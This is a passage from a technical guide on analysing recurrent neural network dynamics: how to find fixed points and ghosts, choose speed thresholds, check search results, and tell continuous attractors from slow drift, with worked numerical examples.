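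mrnntorch's *elman_fp_finder* has the same tolerance, iteration limit, learning rate and uniqueness distance as rnntoolkit. Such values seem to pass from one library to the next, so a default is not evidence that a setting suits a particular network.

### The limit of 32-bit arithmetic

Rounding prevents q from reliably reaching very small values. For numbers between 1 and 2, a 32-bit format has a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If every unit's change is wrong by roughly this amount, then for 100 units

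q ≈ ½ × 100 × (6 × 10⁻⁸)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

This estimate is rough, because adding up many inputs to a unit can increase the error and smaller activities reduce it. But it shows that the common tolerance of 10⁻¹² is close to the limit. For 1,000 units of similar size, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻¹², so the search may never meet the tolerance.

The search can also stop when q no longer improves, but that rule is little help here. At a learning rate of 1, canns's default tolerance for the change in q is 10⁻²⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 10⁻¹² are about 10⁻¹⁹ apart, so the change in q can be within the tolerance only if it is exactly zero.

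With 64-bit numbers, the same estimate for 100 units is about 6 × 10⁻³¹. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks, which is sensible in 64-bit arithmetic but far too small to achieve in 32-bit.

Rounding error depends on the weights and the state, so a single cut-off does not account for how it varies. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) instead calculate a bound on the rounding error for each unit at each state they test. If the computed change in any unit exceeds its bound, the state is certainly not a fixed point. Otherwise, rounding error could account for all the changes, so the state may be a fixed point.

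### Why ghosts have slow modes

At a minimum of q in a smooth network, the gradient is zero:

JᵀF = 0

At a fixed point, JᵀF = 0 because F is zero. At a ghost, F is not zero, so Jᵀ maps a non-zero vector to zero and is therefore singular. A matrix and its transpose have the same determinant, so J is singular too, and Jv = 0 for some direction v. In the linear approximation, a displacement along v neither grows nor decays, so its time constant is infinite.

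Every exact ghost in a smooth network has a mode that neither grows nor decays in the linear approximation, whatever the network does. This mode follows from choosing a minimum of q, so it isn't evidence of memory. In the one-unit network with an input of −0.25, for example, the slope at the ghost near x = +0.66 is exactly zero. The state only slows down as it passes the ghost, although the linear approximation suggests perfect memory there.

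The argument forces only one zero mode, so if a ghost has two modes with eigenvalues near zero, the search cannot account for both. In the network that Sussillo and Barak trained to average the last two pulses, all slow points had two near-zero eigenvalues, as one would expect if the network stores two values. So at least one of those modes must come from the network itself.

At a ghost, F is a zero eigenvector of Jᵀ, not of J as Sussillo and Barak describe it. If J is not symmetric, the zero eigenvectors of J and Jᵀ can point in very different directions. Suppose J has rows (0, 5) and (0, −1), and F is (ε, 5ε), where ε is small. J's zero eigenvector lies along the first unit, but most of the velocity is in the second. In the linear approximation, the second unit soon settles, and its effect on the first raises the drift along J's zero eigenvector to 26ε. The speed at the ghost itself is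 only about 5.1ε, so q there underestimates the drift.

A search that stops early does not reach an exact minimum, so J need not be singular. The useful quantity is

r = |JᵀF| / |F|

because the smallest singular value of J can't be larger than r. If r is tiny, J must be nearly singular. If r is close to 1, the search has not forced J to have a slow mode, and the result may simply be an unfinished approach to an ordinary fixed point. A small r does not prove that the point is a ghost, since a search approaching a real fixed point along a slow direction also gives a small r. In a strongly non-normal network, J can have a very small singular value without having any eigenvalue near zero.

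Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, have another exception. The update has kinks where units switch on or off, and q can have a minimum at a kink without its gradient being zero on either side. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 2 max(x, 0) + 0.1

F is 0.1 − x below zero, with a slope of −1, and 0.1 + x above zero, with a slope of +1. The minimum of q is at x = 0, where F is 0.1 and q is 0.005. The time constant on each side is 1, so this ghost has no slow mode. Software that uses the left-hand slope at zero would label it a stable point with a time constant of 1, although the network has no fixed points.

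### The 2013 ghost

Sussillo and Barak illustrate ghosts with a two-dimensional system:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is negative, the system has two fixed points, a saddle and a stable point, at x₁ = x₂ = ½ ± √(−a). They merge when a reaches zero and disappear when a is positive. At a = 0.3, the only minimum of q is at (0.5, 0.65), where the velocity is (−0.15, −0.15) and q is 0.0225. Every successful minimisation therefore ends there.

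The Jacobian at this ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying it by the velocity gives zero, as the general argument requires. Its eigenvalues are 0, along (1, 1), and −2, along (1, −1). The manuscript incorrectly gives the second eigenvalue as −√2.

The ghost acts as a funnel because the eigenvalue of −2 squeezes trajectories from a wide area into a narrow path, and the remaining velocity carries them along it. In the linear approximation, differences along (1, −1) shrink to 5% of their size in 1.5 time units. During that time, the state drifts only about 0.32 along the diagonal. In this system the trajectories then run off towards infinity, while in a network with bounded activity they would move to another part of the state space.

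The time a trajectory takes to pass the ghost depends on a, even though the Jacobian there is the same for every positive a. For small a, the passage time is about 2π/√a, or roughly 115 time units for a = 0.003 and 1,150 for a = 0.00003. The time constant is infinite in both cases, so it can't be used to estimate how long the network stays near the ghost. That duration depends on the remaining velocity and on the curvature of F.

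### What the search can miss

The points an analyst finds depend on where the searches start. In the one-unit network with no input, gradient descent with small steps finds the unstable point at 0 only if it starts between about −0.66 and +0.66. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to starts at +1.29 hardly helps, because the noise would have to move a start by more than six standard deviations to bring it into that range.

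The three-bit memory network shows that searching from many starting states may not be enough to find every fixed point. Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches from states on its trajectories, covering the transitions between stored values, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and represented the stored values, two had four growing directions each, and the remaining 16 were saddles with one growing direction.

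These counts fail the test used above for the sine-wave network, which requires the scores of +1 and −1 to add up to 1. Here they add up to 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so at least seven fixed points are missing unless some of the 26 are ghosts.

An idealised version suggests where they might be. Three separate one-bit memories, each with two stable points and one unstable point, have 3³ = 27 fixed points between them. Eight are stable, 12 have one growing direction, six have two, and one has three, so the total is 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1. The points with two or three growing directions lie where two or three bits are halfway through a change at once. Sussillo and Barak illustrate the transitions with pulses that flip one bit at a time, and the resulting trajectories would seldom pass near those points.

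The 26 points are not a full account of the network because some points are missing, but this doesn't undermine every use of the portrait. The test with input pulses of different sizes is still good evidence that one particular saddle governs one transition.

The averaging network fails the same test. The search found two fixed points, one stable and one with a single growing direction, so the total is 0. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that both might be ghosts, since q was around 10⁻²¹ at both points, but treat them as fixed points because the difference would have no practical effect. That is reasonable for a task lasting seconds, although q was billions of times larger than the 64-bit rounding limit.

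### Following a curve through the fixed points

Other methods are less dependent on starting states. Katz and Reggia choose a fixed direction c and look for all states where the change F is parallel to it:

F(x) = αc

This is one equation per unit, with one extra unknown, α, so the solutions normally form curves. Katz and Reggia call the set of solutions a directional fiber. It contains every fixed point, whatever the choice of c, because F is zero at a fixed point and the equation then holds with α = 0. The program moves along a curve in small steps, using Newton's method to stay on it, and records a fixed point wherever α reaches zero.

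The 2013 system makes this easy to see. If c = (1, 0), the second component of F must be zero, so the fiber is the straight line x₁ = x₂. On that line,

α = −(x₁ − ½)² − a

With a = −0.3, α is zero at two places, the saddle and the stable point. With a = 0.3, α is never zero, which proves there are no fixed points, whereas minimising q would return only the ghost.

In larger networks, the fiber may consist of several separate curves, and the program follows only the one it starts on. Katz and Reggia developed the method for discrete networks with the update tanh(Wx). If W is invertible, they can calculate a step length that guarantees Newton's method lands on the correct part of the curve at each step, but this does not ensure that the program reaches every curve.

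Their comparison of fiber following with a speed-minimising solver shows that both methods can miss many fixed points. In one 64-unit network, fiber following found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that fiber following missed. The test for rounding error does not explain the gap, because counting every borderline solver result as a separate fixed point would have added only 86.

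### Searching the regions of a ReLU network

ReLU networks allow a more direct approach, because the update is exactly linear while the same units stay on. With M units there are 2ᴹ combinations of on and off, each with its own region of the state space. For each region, solving one set of linear equations gives a candidate fixed point. The candidate is a real fixed point if it lies inside that region and a "virtual" one otherwise.

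In the one-unit ReLU network above, the equation for x below zero gives a candidate fixed point at +0.1, and the equation for x above zero gives one at −0.1. Each lies outside the region where its equation applies, so the network has no fixed point. If the constant input changes from 0.1 to −0.1, the candidates move to −0.1 and +0.1 respectively. Each is then inside its own region, so both are fixed points.

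Checking every region soon becomes impractical as the number of units, M, grows, because there are 2ᴹ regions. If there are m fixed points and the analyst tries regions in random order, the expected number of tries needed to find the first is (2ᴹ + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 units and one fixed point, that is about 524,000.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, offer a shortcut called SCYFI, which searches for cycles as well as fixed points. It starts in a random region and solves for that region's candidate fixed point. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI moves to the region where it lies and solves again. It repeats this until it finds a real fixed point or reaches a limit, then restarts from another random region. In the one-unit example with no fixed point, it would alternate between the two regions until it reached the limit.

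Eisenmann and colleagues measured how the number of regions SCYFI visits grows with network size, using networks constructed to have one known fixed point. In the cases they consider reasonable, the number grew polynomially or more slowly. This is encouraging, but finding one known point is easier than finding all of a network's fixed points. They show that SCYFI almost surely succeeds with enough restarts, but there is no general way to know how many are enough.

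Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, give an exact method for finding the fixed points of piecewise-linear networks with low-rank weights. If the weight matrix has rank R, the recurrent input always lies in an R-dimensional subspace. With no external input, activity outside that subspace decays, so all the fixed points lie within it, and the method only has to check the linear regions that cross it.

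Suppose there are 60 ReLU units and the rank is 2. Each unit's threshold is then a line across a plane, and 60 lines divide a plane into at most

1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831

regions, compared with about 10¹⁸ combinations of on and off. The algorithm finds where each pair of lines crosses, lists the regions around each crossing, and solves for the candidate in each region. This takes at most 3,601 sets of two equations, after which the list of isolated fixed points is complete.

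Pals and colleagues compared the two methods on a network of this size that they trained to remember one of eight angles. The network had 17 fixed points. SCYFI generally did not find all 17 in 20 independent runs when given the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method. It also failed to find all 17 in a similar network with 128 units. Pals and colleagues suggest that random starting regions tend to lead to the same few places. Starting only from regions that cross the subspace improved the results.

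Pals and colleagues note that SCYFI converges in linear time if the norms of the network's leak and recurrent weights add up to no more than 1. But if the sum is below 1, each update brings any two states closer together, so the network has only one fixed point. The speed guarantee is therefore of little use for a network that stores several values.

The exact method also has a practical limit. In general, with N units, rank R and D thresholds per unit, the number of regions is at most

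Σ Dʳ C(N, r), for r from 0 to R

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. Finding the crossings takes up to another Dᴿ C(N, R) sets of equations. For 512 units with two thresholds each and rank 3, the maximum is about 178 million regions. Each extra rank multiplies this by hundreds.

| Method | Suitable networks | Main cost | Does it find every fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
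| Minimising q | Almost any network with computable derivatives | Number of starts × iterations | No guarantee |
| Directional fibers | Developed for tanh networks | Solving N + 1 equations repeatedly along a curve | No guarantee, because there may be other curves |
| SCYFI | ReLU-type networks | One set of M equations for each region visited | Only with enough restarts, and the number is unknown |
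| Exact enumeration | Low-rank, piecewise-linear networks | Up to Dᴿ C(N, R) + Σ Dʳ C(N, r) sets of equations | Yes |

Standard LSTMs and tanh networks are not piecewise linear, so exact enumeration does not apply to them. The analyst usually has to minimise q instead and then test the result.

### Checking a list of points

The first check is to plot the number of distinct points against the number of starts. If the curve is still rising, the search needs more starts. If six of 600 starts each led to a point that no other start reached, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next start will find a new point is about 1%. This estimate applies only to starts chosen in the same way, so a flat curve may just mean that all the starts came from the same area.

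*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* gives a recent example of a very local search. For each of two rhythms, the authors started the search from six points: the average state and five copies of it with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each of the 100 units. All six points were therefore within about 0.1 of the average state, and all led to the same fixed point. The authors conclude that this fixed point appears to be isolated in that neighbourhood, and six starts this close together can't support a stronger conclusion.

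A wider search should also start from states away from the trajectories. Midpoints between pairs of stable points are good places to look for saddles. In the three-bit network, an analyst could also start from the average of the four stored states that share one bit, and from the average of all eight. These averages are close to where the idealised network has its missing points. Any new points may be irrelevant to the task, but reporting them as such is better than deleting them with an outlier rule.

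A second optimiser may find different minima, and Newton's method can also help to separate fixed points from ghosts. It converges in a few steps near a fixed point with an invertible Jacobian, but its steps become large and erratic near a ghost, where the Jacobian is almost singular. In the one-unit network with an input of 0.25, a single Newton step from −0.60, close to the ghost, lands at −1.26. BrainPy includes both gradient descent and a separate solver, so the comparison takes little extra work.

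The analyst should also continue the search from each result in 64-bit arithmetic. At an isolated fixed point, q should fall from around 10⁻¹³ to around 10⁻³⁰. At a ghost, q will stop at a higher value, which may have been too small to detect in 32-bit arithmetic. If two results converge as the search continues, they came from incomplete searches for the same point.

Where the scoring test applies, it offers a quick check, because the total can be 1 only if the number of fixed points is odd. The averaging network's two points and the three-bit network's 26 both fail because those numbers are even. A correct total does not prove that the list is complete, because a missing saddle and a missing stable point cancel out.

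## Setting the speed threshold

The search returns a list of states, each with its own value of q. The analyst keeps a state as a fixed or slow point if its q is below the speed threshold. The right threshold depends on the definition of q, the length of the task and the slowest directions in the network. A threshold copied from another study can easily be too high or too low by a factor of hundreds.

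### Why published thresholds are hard to compare

Studies define q differently. Sussillo and Barak used ½|F|². For their sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used |F|²/N, where N is the number of units, and accepted points below 10⁻⁸. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) also used 10⁻⁸, but applied it to ½|F|², in networks that classify requests to a voice assistant. In a network of 256 units, the sentiment study's threshold would correspond to ½|F|² = 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, which is 128 times looser than the threshold for voice requests.

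A single study can even use two definitions. The methods section of *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) defines q as |F|²/N and then gives ½|F|² as the quantity to minimise. Both are minimised at the same states, but the study's networks have between 128 and 512 state variables, so the second value is 64 to 256 times the first. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) also minimises ½|F|², so a threshold from the earlier sentiment study would correspond to a different speed there.

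The time step also affects what a given threshold means. In a network that runs in Euler steps of length Δ, the change in one step is Δ times the continuous rate of change, so q is Δ² times as large. A step of 0.1 lowers q a hundredfold at every state. BrainPy asks the user to declare whether a system is continuous or discrete, and that choice can have the same effect.

The scale of the activities has a similar effect. If one network's activities are ten times larger than another's but otherwise behave identically, its q is a hundred times larger. Dividing the speed by the length of the state removes this difference. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this in a separate check. They started their networks from randomly chosen states and ran them without input, and the relative speed approached zero within a few steps.

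The table converts some published thresholds into the largest speed |F| that each one accepts.

| Study | Quantity and threshold | Largest speed accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, surface of slow points | Half the squared change, 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 per unit time |
| Sussillo and Barak, starts for long simulations | Half the squared change, 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 per unit time |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Squared change divided by N, 10⁻⁸ | 0.0016 per word if N is 256 |
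| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | Half the squared change, 10⁻⁸ | 0.00014 per word |
| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | Squared change, 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 per step, or 0.0005 per time constant |
| *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* | Half the squared change, 100 slowest of about 1,000 | About 0.0017 per step, or 0.0085 per time constant |

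The rhythm-switching threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ is about 800 times stricter than 10⁻⁴, after correcting for the missing ½ and for the step of 0.02 with which each unit in that network starts training. Without these corrections, it would appear a million times stricter. The figure of 800 is approximate because the units learn their own steps during training. The choice of threshold hardly mattered in that study, since the points it found had values below 10⁻¹⁸.

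The study in the last row trained networks on memory tasks while pushing their connections towards patterns derived from individual people's brain scans. It kept the 100 slowest points for each of two delay periods rather than setting a fixed threshold, and the resulting cut-offs averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The largest eigenvalue at these points tended to be smaller in networks based on brains with a wider range along a sensory-to-association axis, with correlations of −0.42 and −0.38.

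Those networks also had lower cut-offs (correlations of −0.26 and −0.23), so the study measured their eigenvalues at slower points. Keeping a fixed number of results also produces 100 "slow points" for any network, even one with no useful slow states. Repeating the comparison with the same speed threshold for every network would show whether the difference in eigenvalues remains.

### How one fixed point can look like a line

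The distance formula used earlier to explain duplicate search results also gives the size of the region that a threshold accepts. Along a direction in which the Jacobian J has singular value σ, a threshold ε accepts states up to √(2ε)/σ away on each side of a fixed point. With σ = 0.001, a threshold of 10⁻⁶ accepts a segment about 2.8 units long, and a threshold of 10⁻⁸ one about 0.28 long. With σ = 1, the segment for 10⁻⁶ is only about 0.0028 long. If a fixed point has both of these singular values, the accepted region is a thousand times longer in one direction than in the other, and a plot of states from it would look like a line attractor even though there is only one fixed point.

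In a non-normal network, this problem can be hard to see from the eigenvalues. The matrix in the earlier discrete example, with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so both eigenvalues of J are −0.5. But the smallest singular value of J is about 0.05, so the accepted region is about ten times longer than an estimate from the eigenvalues would give.

A loose threshold can also merge several fixed points into one continuous range of accepted states. With a feedback weight of 1.01, the one-unit network has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.17. The speed between them never exceeds about 0.00066, so q stays below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Every state from −0.22 to +0.22 therefore meets a threshold of q < 10⁻⁶.

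Whether the results fill such a region depends on when the search stops. To collect slow points, Sussillo and Barak stopped each search as soon as q fell below the chosen value, which leaves results scattered through the region. If each search continues until it converges, the results gather at the minima of q, so a loose final threshold does less harm.

A loose threshold worked well in an example from BrainPy's *High-dimensional Analyzers*. The program ran 1,000 searches on a model with two variables and kept the 948 results with a squared speed below 10⁻⁵. Merging results within 0.025 of each other left three points, which nearly matched those from a separate phase-plane analysis.

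The same example shows why the analyst should check q for each result. The search stopped when the average q over all 1,000 results fell below 10⁻⁵, but 52 results were still above that value. renn also applies its stopping tolerance to the average q. With 1,000 starts and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a single result could have a q of almost 10⁻⁵ when the search stops.

### How far a slow point drifts during the task

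A slow point is useful as a memory if the state stays close to it for as long as the task requires. If the speed stays constant, the state moves at most

T√(2q)

in time T. The analyst can choose the largest acceptable drift, D, and work backwards to a threshold of ½(D/T)². Suppose a network has to keep apart states that are 0.1 units from their neighbours. A drift of 0.05 could take a state halfway to the next one, so D should be well below that. Even a limit of 0.05 gives a threshold of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for a task lasting 100 time units, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ for one lasting 10.

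The same threshold can therefore suit one dataset but not another. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* covers Yelp reviews averaging 143 words and Reddit comments averaging 16. In a network of 256 units, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ on |F|²/N allows a drift of 0.23 over an average review but only 0.026 over an average comment.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' threshold of 10⁻⁸ may be much stricter than necessary for the voice requests. A state at that threshold would drift by at most about 0.0014 during a ten-word request, while the stable points lie 3.7 to 4.7 units from the origin on average. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ would still limit the drift to 0.14.

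This matters for the study's main result, that its networks had three to five stable points and several saddles. The team calls this unexpected because earlier text classifiers had lines or surfaces of approximate fixed points. The networks may really work differently, but a strict threshold could also have removed states that barely move during a request. Repeating the search with looser thresholds would help distinguish between these explanations.

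The drift formula fails if the speed changes along the way. In a direction that grows at rate λ, the distance is

|F|(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

With q = 10⁻⁸, λ = 0.05 and T = 100, this gives a distance of 0.42, compared with 0.014 at constant speed. In a decaying direction, the state slows down and travels less far than it would at constant speed. Running the network from each accepted state for the length of the task, under the same constant input, accounts for all of these effects and takes little computation.

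Noise limits how slow a point needs to be. Sussillo and Barak point out that a very slow point and a fixed point may behave identically in a noisy network. In the study based on brain scans, noise moves each active unit by about 0.032 per step, while the speed at the average cut-off is about 0.0017. Along a direction in which perturbations neither grow nor decay, noise moves the state by about 0.032√T after T steps and drift moves it by 0.0017T, so drift exceeds noise only after roughly 350 steps.

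### Testing for a true fixed point nearby

Low speed does not prove that a fixed point exists. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a condition that does. Let σ be the smallest singular value of J at the candidate state, and let K limit how quickly the Jacobian changes, so that moving a distance d changes it by at most Kd. A true fixed point exists nearby if

h = |F|K/σ² ≤ ½

The condition has a simple interpretation. One step of Newton's method from the candidate has a length of at most |F|/σ, and over that distance the Jacobian changes by at most K|F|/σ. The test requires this change to be no more than half of σ, so the linear approximation remains good enough for Newton's method to converge. The fixed point is then within

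(σ/K)(1 − √(1 − 2h))

of the candidate, which is never more than 2|F|/σ. The limit K has to hold throughout that distance.

For a continuous network whose recurrent input is W tanh(x), K can be 0.77 times the largest singular value of W, because the slope of tanh changes by at most 0.77 per unit of x. In the one-unit network with a weight of 1.5, this gives K = 1.155.

At the state x = 1.28 with no input, the speed is 0.0047 and the slope is −0.600, so h is about 0.015 and the test passes. The theorem guarantees a fixed point within 0.0080 of this state, and the actual one is 0.0078 away.

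At x = −0.60 with an input of 0.25, close to the ghost, the speed is 0.044 and the slope is only 0.067, so h is about 11 and the test fails. In this case the network has no fixed point nearby, as its only one is at +1.64.

A candidate can fail the test even when there is a fixed point nearby. With a weight of 1.01 and no input, the state x = 0.16 is only 0.013 from a fixed point, but it fails because the general value of K gives h = 0.77. If K is calculated only for states between 0.13 and 0.19, it can be as low as 0.37, which lowers h to 0.37 and passes the test. When a candidate narrowly fails, it is worth calculating K for its immediate surroundings.

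The condition also shows how strict a threshold must be to confirm fixed points with slow directions. The largest q that satisfies the condition is σ⁴/(8K²).

| Smallest singular value σ | Largest q that passes, with K = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |

At σ = 0.001, the common threshold of 10⁻⁸ is about 80,000 times too high. The required value is around the rounding limit for 100 units in 32-bit arithmetic, so the analyst needs 64-bit numbers. Exact ghosts in smooth networks and points on a perfect continuous attractor always fail the test because J is singular at both, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

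One of the voice-request networks would be a good case for the test. It is a 10-unit GRU, a network with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues reported 12 fixed points, of which five were stable, six were saddles with one growing direction and one was a saddle with two. But the odd-number rule described earlier also applies to this network, because its fixed points are the solutions of x = c(x), where c is bounded between −1 and 1. Unless one of the points lies exactly at a bifurcation, the search either missed a fixed point or accepted a ghost.

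### The moving-average network at different thresholds

Sussillo and Barak's averaging network shows how much the portrait can depend on the threshold. The network has 100 units and must remember the last two pulses. One input carries the pulses, with values between −1 and 1, and another signals when a pulse is present. After training, the mean squared error was around 10⁻⁷, or a typical output error of about 0.0003.

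Sussillo and Barak varied the threshold from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ and tried 200 times at each level to find a slow point. The points with q up to 10⁻⁴ formed a two-dimensional surface, consistent with the two near-zero eigenvalues. A separate search, with a tolerance of 10⁻²⁷ and up to 10,000 iterations, found only the stable point and the saddle described earlier.

To see how the surface was related to the two points, Sussillo and Barak started the network from slow points with q up to 10⁻⁷ and ran it for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. The states moved slowly along the surface in a pattern organised by the two points.

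The drift formula explains why the network behaves differently on these timescales. If one time unit in the network's equations is a second, a state with q = 10⁻⁷ moves at most about 0.013 in 30 seconds but up to 0.45 in 1,000 seconds, assuming constant speed. The surface therefore stores two numbers well for the length of a trial, but the network loses them over much longer periods.

An analyst who accepted only the two slowest points would miss this memory. Those points, one stable and one a saddle, suggest that the network eventually forgets both numbers. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the network performs a 30-second task.

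At the loosest threshold, q = 10⁻⁴, the state could move by as much as 0.42 in 30 seconds. The network's output errors are so small that the states it normally uses must either move more slowly than this or drift in ways that hardly affect the output. This threshold is useful for seeing the shape of the surface, but it does not show that every point on the surface can hold a memory for a whole trial.

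When Sussillo and Barak replaced the same network with linear systems, they needed a different threshold and chose 10⁻¹⁰. A lower threshold would have given better linear systems but covered less of the surface.

They also tested whether the surface depended on finely tuned weights by adding random noise to the recurrent weights, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. They made 50 altered networks at each noise level and measured each network's error on 1,000 examples.

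At a standard deviation of 0.006, the outputs drifted noticeably, but the mean squared error averaged less than 0.01. A network that always answered zero would have an error of about 0.17. In the example Sussillo and Barak examined, the surface was still in roughly the same place, but q had risen at all the slow points and there was also a fixed point away from the surface.

This result supports including slow points in the analysis. A strict threshold applied to the altered network could have kept the detached fixed point and excluded the surface. The test also shows why an analyst should check a threshold chosen for the original network before using it on a damaged copy, where the slow states may remain but have a higher q.

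### Relaxing the state for too long

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, chose their slow states by how well those states represented the information in the task. They trained networks of 512 units to guide a simulated agent around a square arena. The agent could detect only the eight cells next to it, so the network had to track the agent's position from its movements and the walls it had met.

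Before the agent learned to find rewards, some networks learned to report its position and others which wall it had last touched. Xu and Barak recorded the networks' states as the agent moved around. They then ran each network for m more steps from each recorded state, with the average of the four possible actions as a constant input. Unlike minimising q, this method generally misses saddles.

To choose the number of relaxation steps, m, Xu and Barak took states from new runs and estimated the agent's position from the 15 nearest relaxed states. In a network trained to report position, accuracy began to fall at about m = 25. They concluded that further relaxation led to fixed points that were irrelevant to the task. With fewer steps, they found a set of roughly four surfaces, one for each wall, on which position varied smoothly.

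The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the most completely settled states are not always the most informative, but it does not show exactly what happens to the position information. The test compares unrelaxed states from new runs with relaxed states from old ones, so accuracy could fall because the two sets have moved apart, even if the relaxed states still differ from one another by position. Relaxing both sets by the same number of steps would distinguish this from a loss of position information. The agent also never receives the average action as an input in normal operation, so some of the movement may be a response to that input.

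The number of relaxation steps can also affect which type of memory a network appears to have. In the standard networks trained to remember walls, the relaxed states formed four separate points. In an LSTM trained on the same task, they still formed extended regions after 20 steps. Xu and Barak suspected that longer relaxation might reduce these regions to points too.

### Running and reading a threshold sweep

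The best way to see how far the portrait depends on the threshold is to repeat the analysis at a wide range of values:

1. Write down the exact definition of q, the number of units and the time step. Convert the thresholds into speeds per unit of task time.

2. Choose thresholds from well above the value suggested by the drift formula down to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Factors of 10 are usually small enough, with finer steps wherever the portrait changes.

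3. At each threshold, run new searches from the same starting states and stop each one as soon as q falls below the threshold. Filtering a single list of converged results is not enough, because those results have already left the slow regions.

4. Record the number of separate groups of points, the length of each group and the number of slow modes. Run the network from a sample of the points for the duration of the task and measure how far they move.

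5. Continue the searches to convergence and apply the Newton–Kantorovich test to the results.

The one-unit network with a weight of 1.01 gives a simple example. The table shows the full range of states that each threshold accepts.

| Threshold | Accepted states | Drift in 100 time units at the threshold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | One segment, 0.45 long | 0.14 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Three segments, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.049 long | 0.045 |
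| 10⁻⁸ | Three segments, 0.014, 0.028 and 0.014 long | 0.014 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Three segments, 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0014 long | 0.0014 |

When the threshold ε is lowered from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰, each segment becomes ten times shorter, as expected around an isolated fixed point, where length is proportional to √ε. A supposed line attractor that shrinks this way from the loosest threshold onwards is probably a single fixed point with a slow direction.

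Tightening the threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ breaks the segment into three, because states in parts of it move too fast to meet the stricter threshold. Whether the break matters depends on how long the task lasts. Over 10 time units, any state between the outer fixed points moves by less than 0.007, so the network can hold a continuous range of values to about that precision. Over 1,000 time units, a state that starts at 0.01 ends close to +0.17, and the network can store little more than the sign of the starting value.

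The group of points around a ghost, by contrast, shrinks as the threshold falls towards the ghost's own q, then disappears. If this happens at a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the speed at the ghost is about 0.000045. At that speed, the state would take more than 2,000 time units to move 0.1, so the ghost may still act as a memory in a short task.

As the speed threshold is lowered, a slow surface keeps most of its extent over a range of thresholds and then breaks up. The threshold at which it breaks up gives the speed of its faster parts. If the network's state drifts very little in those parts during the task, the conclusion that the network can hold a continuous range of values does not depend on the exact threshold. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that other thresholds gave similar results for their sentiment networks. This is reassuring, but the claim would be much easier to judge with the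 range of thresholds and the length of the line at each one.

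## Telling a continuous attractor from a slow drift

A threshold sweep shows how slow the states along a line are, but not where they end up. At least four kinds of system can produce a line of slow points. The line may be a continuous attractor, in which every state is a fixed point. It may contain a few attractors separated by saddles, so that each state drifts slowly towards one of the attractors. All the states may be drifting towards a single attractor, if a loose speed threshold has included enough slow states near it to form a line. If the line closes into a ring, it may be a slow cycle with no fixed points. These systems can behave almost identically during a task but differ greatly in what they retain afterwards.

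### A line attractor that a 1% change destroys

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a small example with two units:

dx/dt = −x + [Wx + b]₊

W has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), b is (1, 1), and the brackets set negative values to zero. Each unit receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other. While both units are active, their equations have the same right-hand side, 1 − x₁ − x₂, so every state on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point.

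The Jacobian on the line has −1 in every entry. Its eigenvalues are −2 along (1, 1), which points off the line, and 0 along (1, −1), which points along it.

The eigenvalue along the line is zero only when the inhibition exactly balances the leak. If the weight between the units is −w instead of −1, that eigenvalue becomes w − 1.

| w | Eigenvalues along and off the line | Fixed points | Where states on the line end up |
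|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and −2 | The whole line | Where they started |
| 0.99 | −0.01 and −1.99 | One stable point, near the middle | The middle |
| 1.01 | +0.01 and −2.01 | A saddle near the middle and a stable point at each end | The nearer end |

In all three networks, the speed along the slow line is at most about 0.007, so q is at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A search that stops at q < 10⁻⁴ would return much the same line for all three.

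Ságodi and colleagues also consider random changes to all four weights. The line survives with probability zero. Three-quarters of the changes leave one fixed point, and a quarter leave three. Only one unit is active at each end of the line, and that end becomes an attractor if the unit's weight onto itself increases by more than its weight onto the other unit. If the changes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each end becomes an attractor half the time. Both ends therefore become attractors a quarter of the time, which gives the three fixed points.

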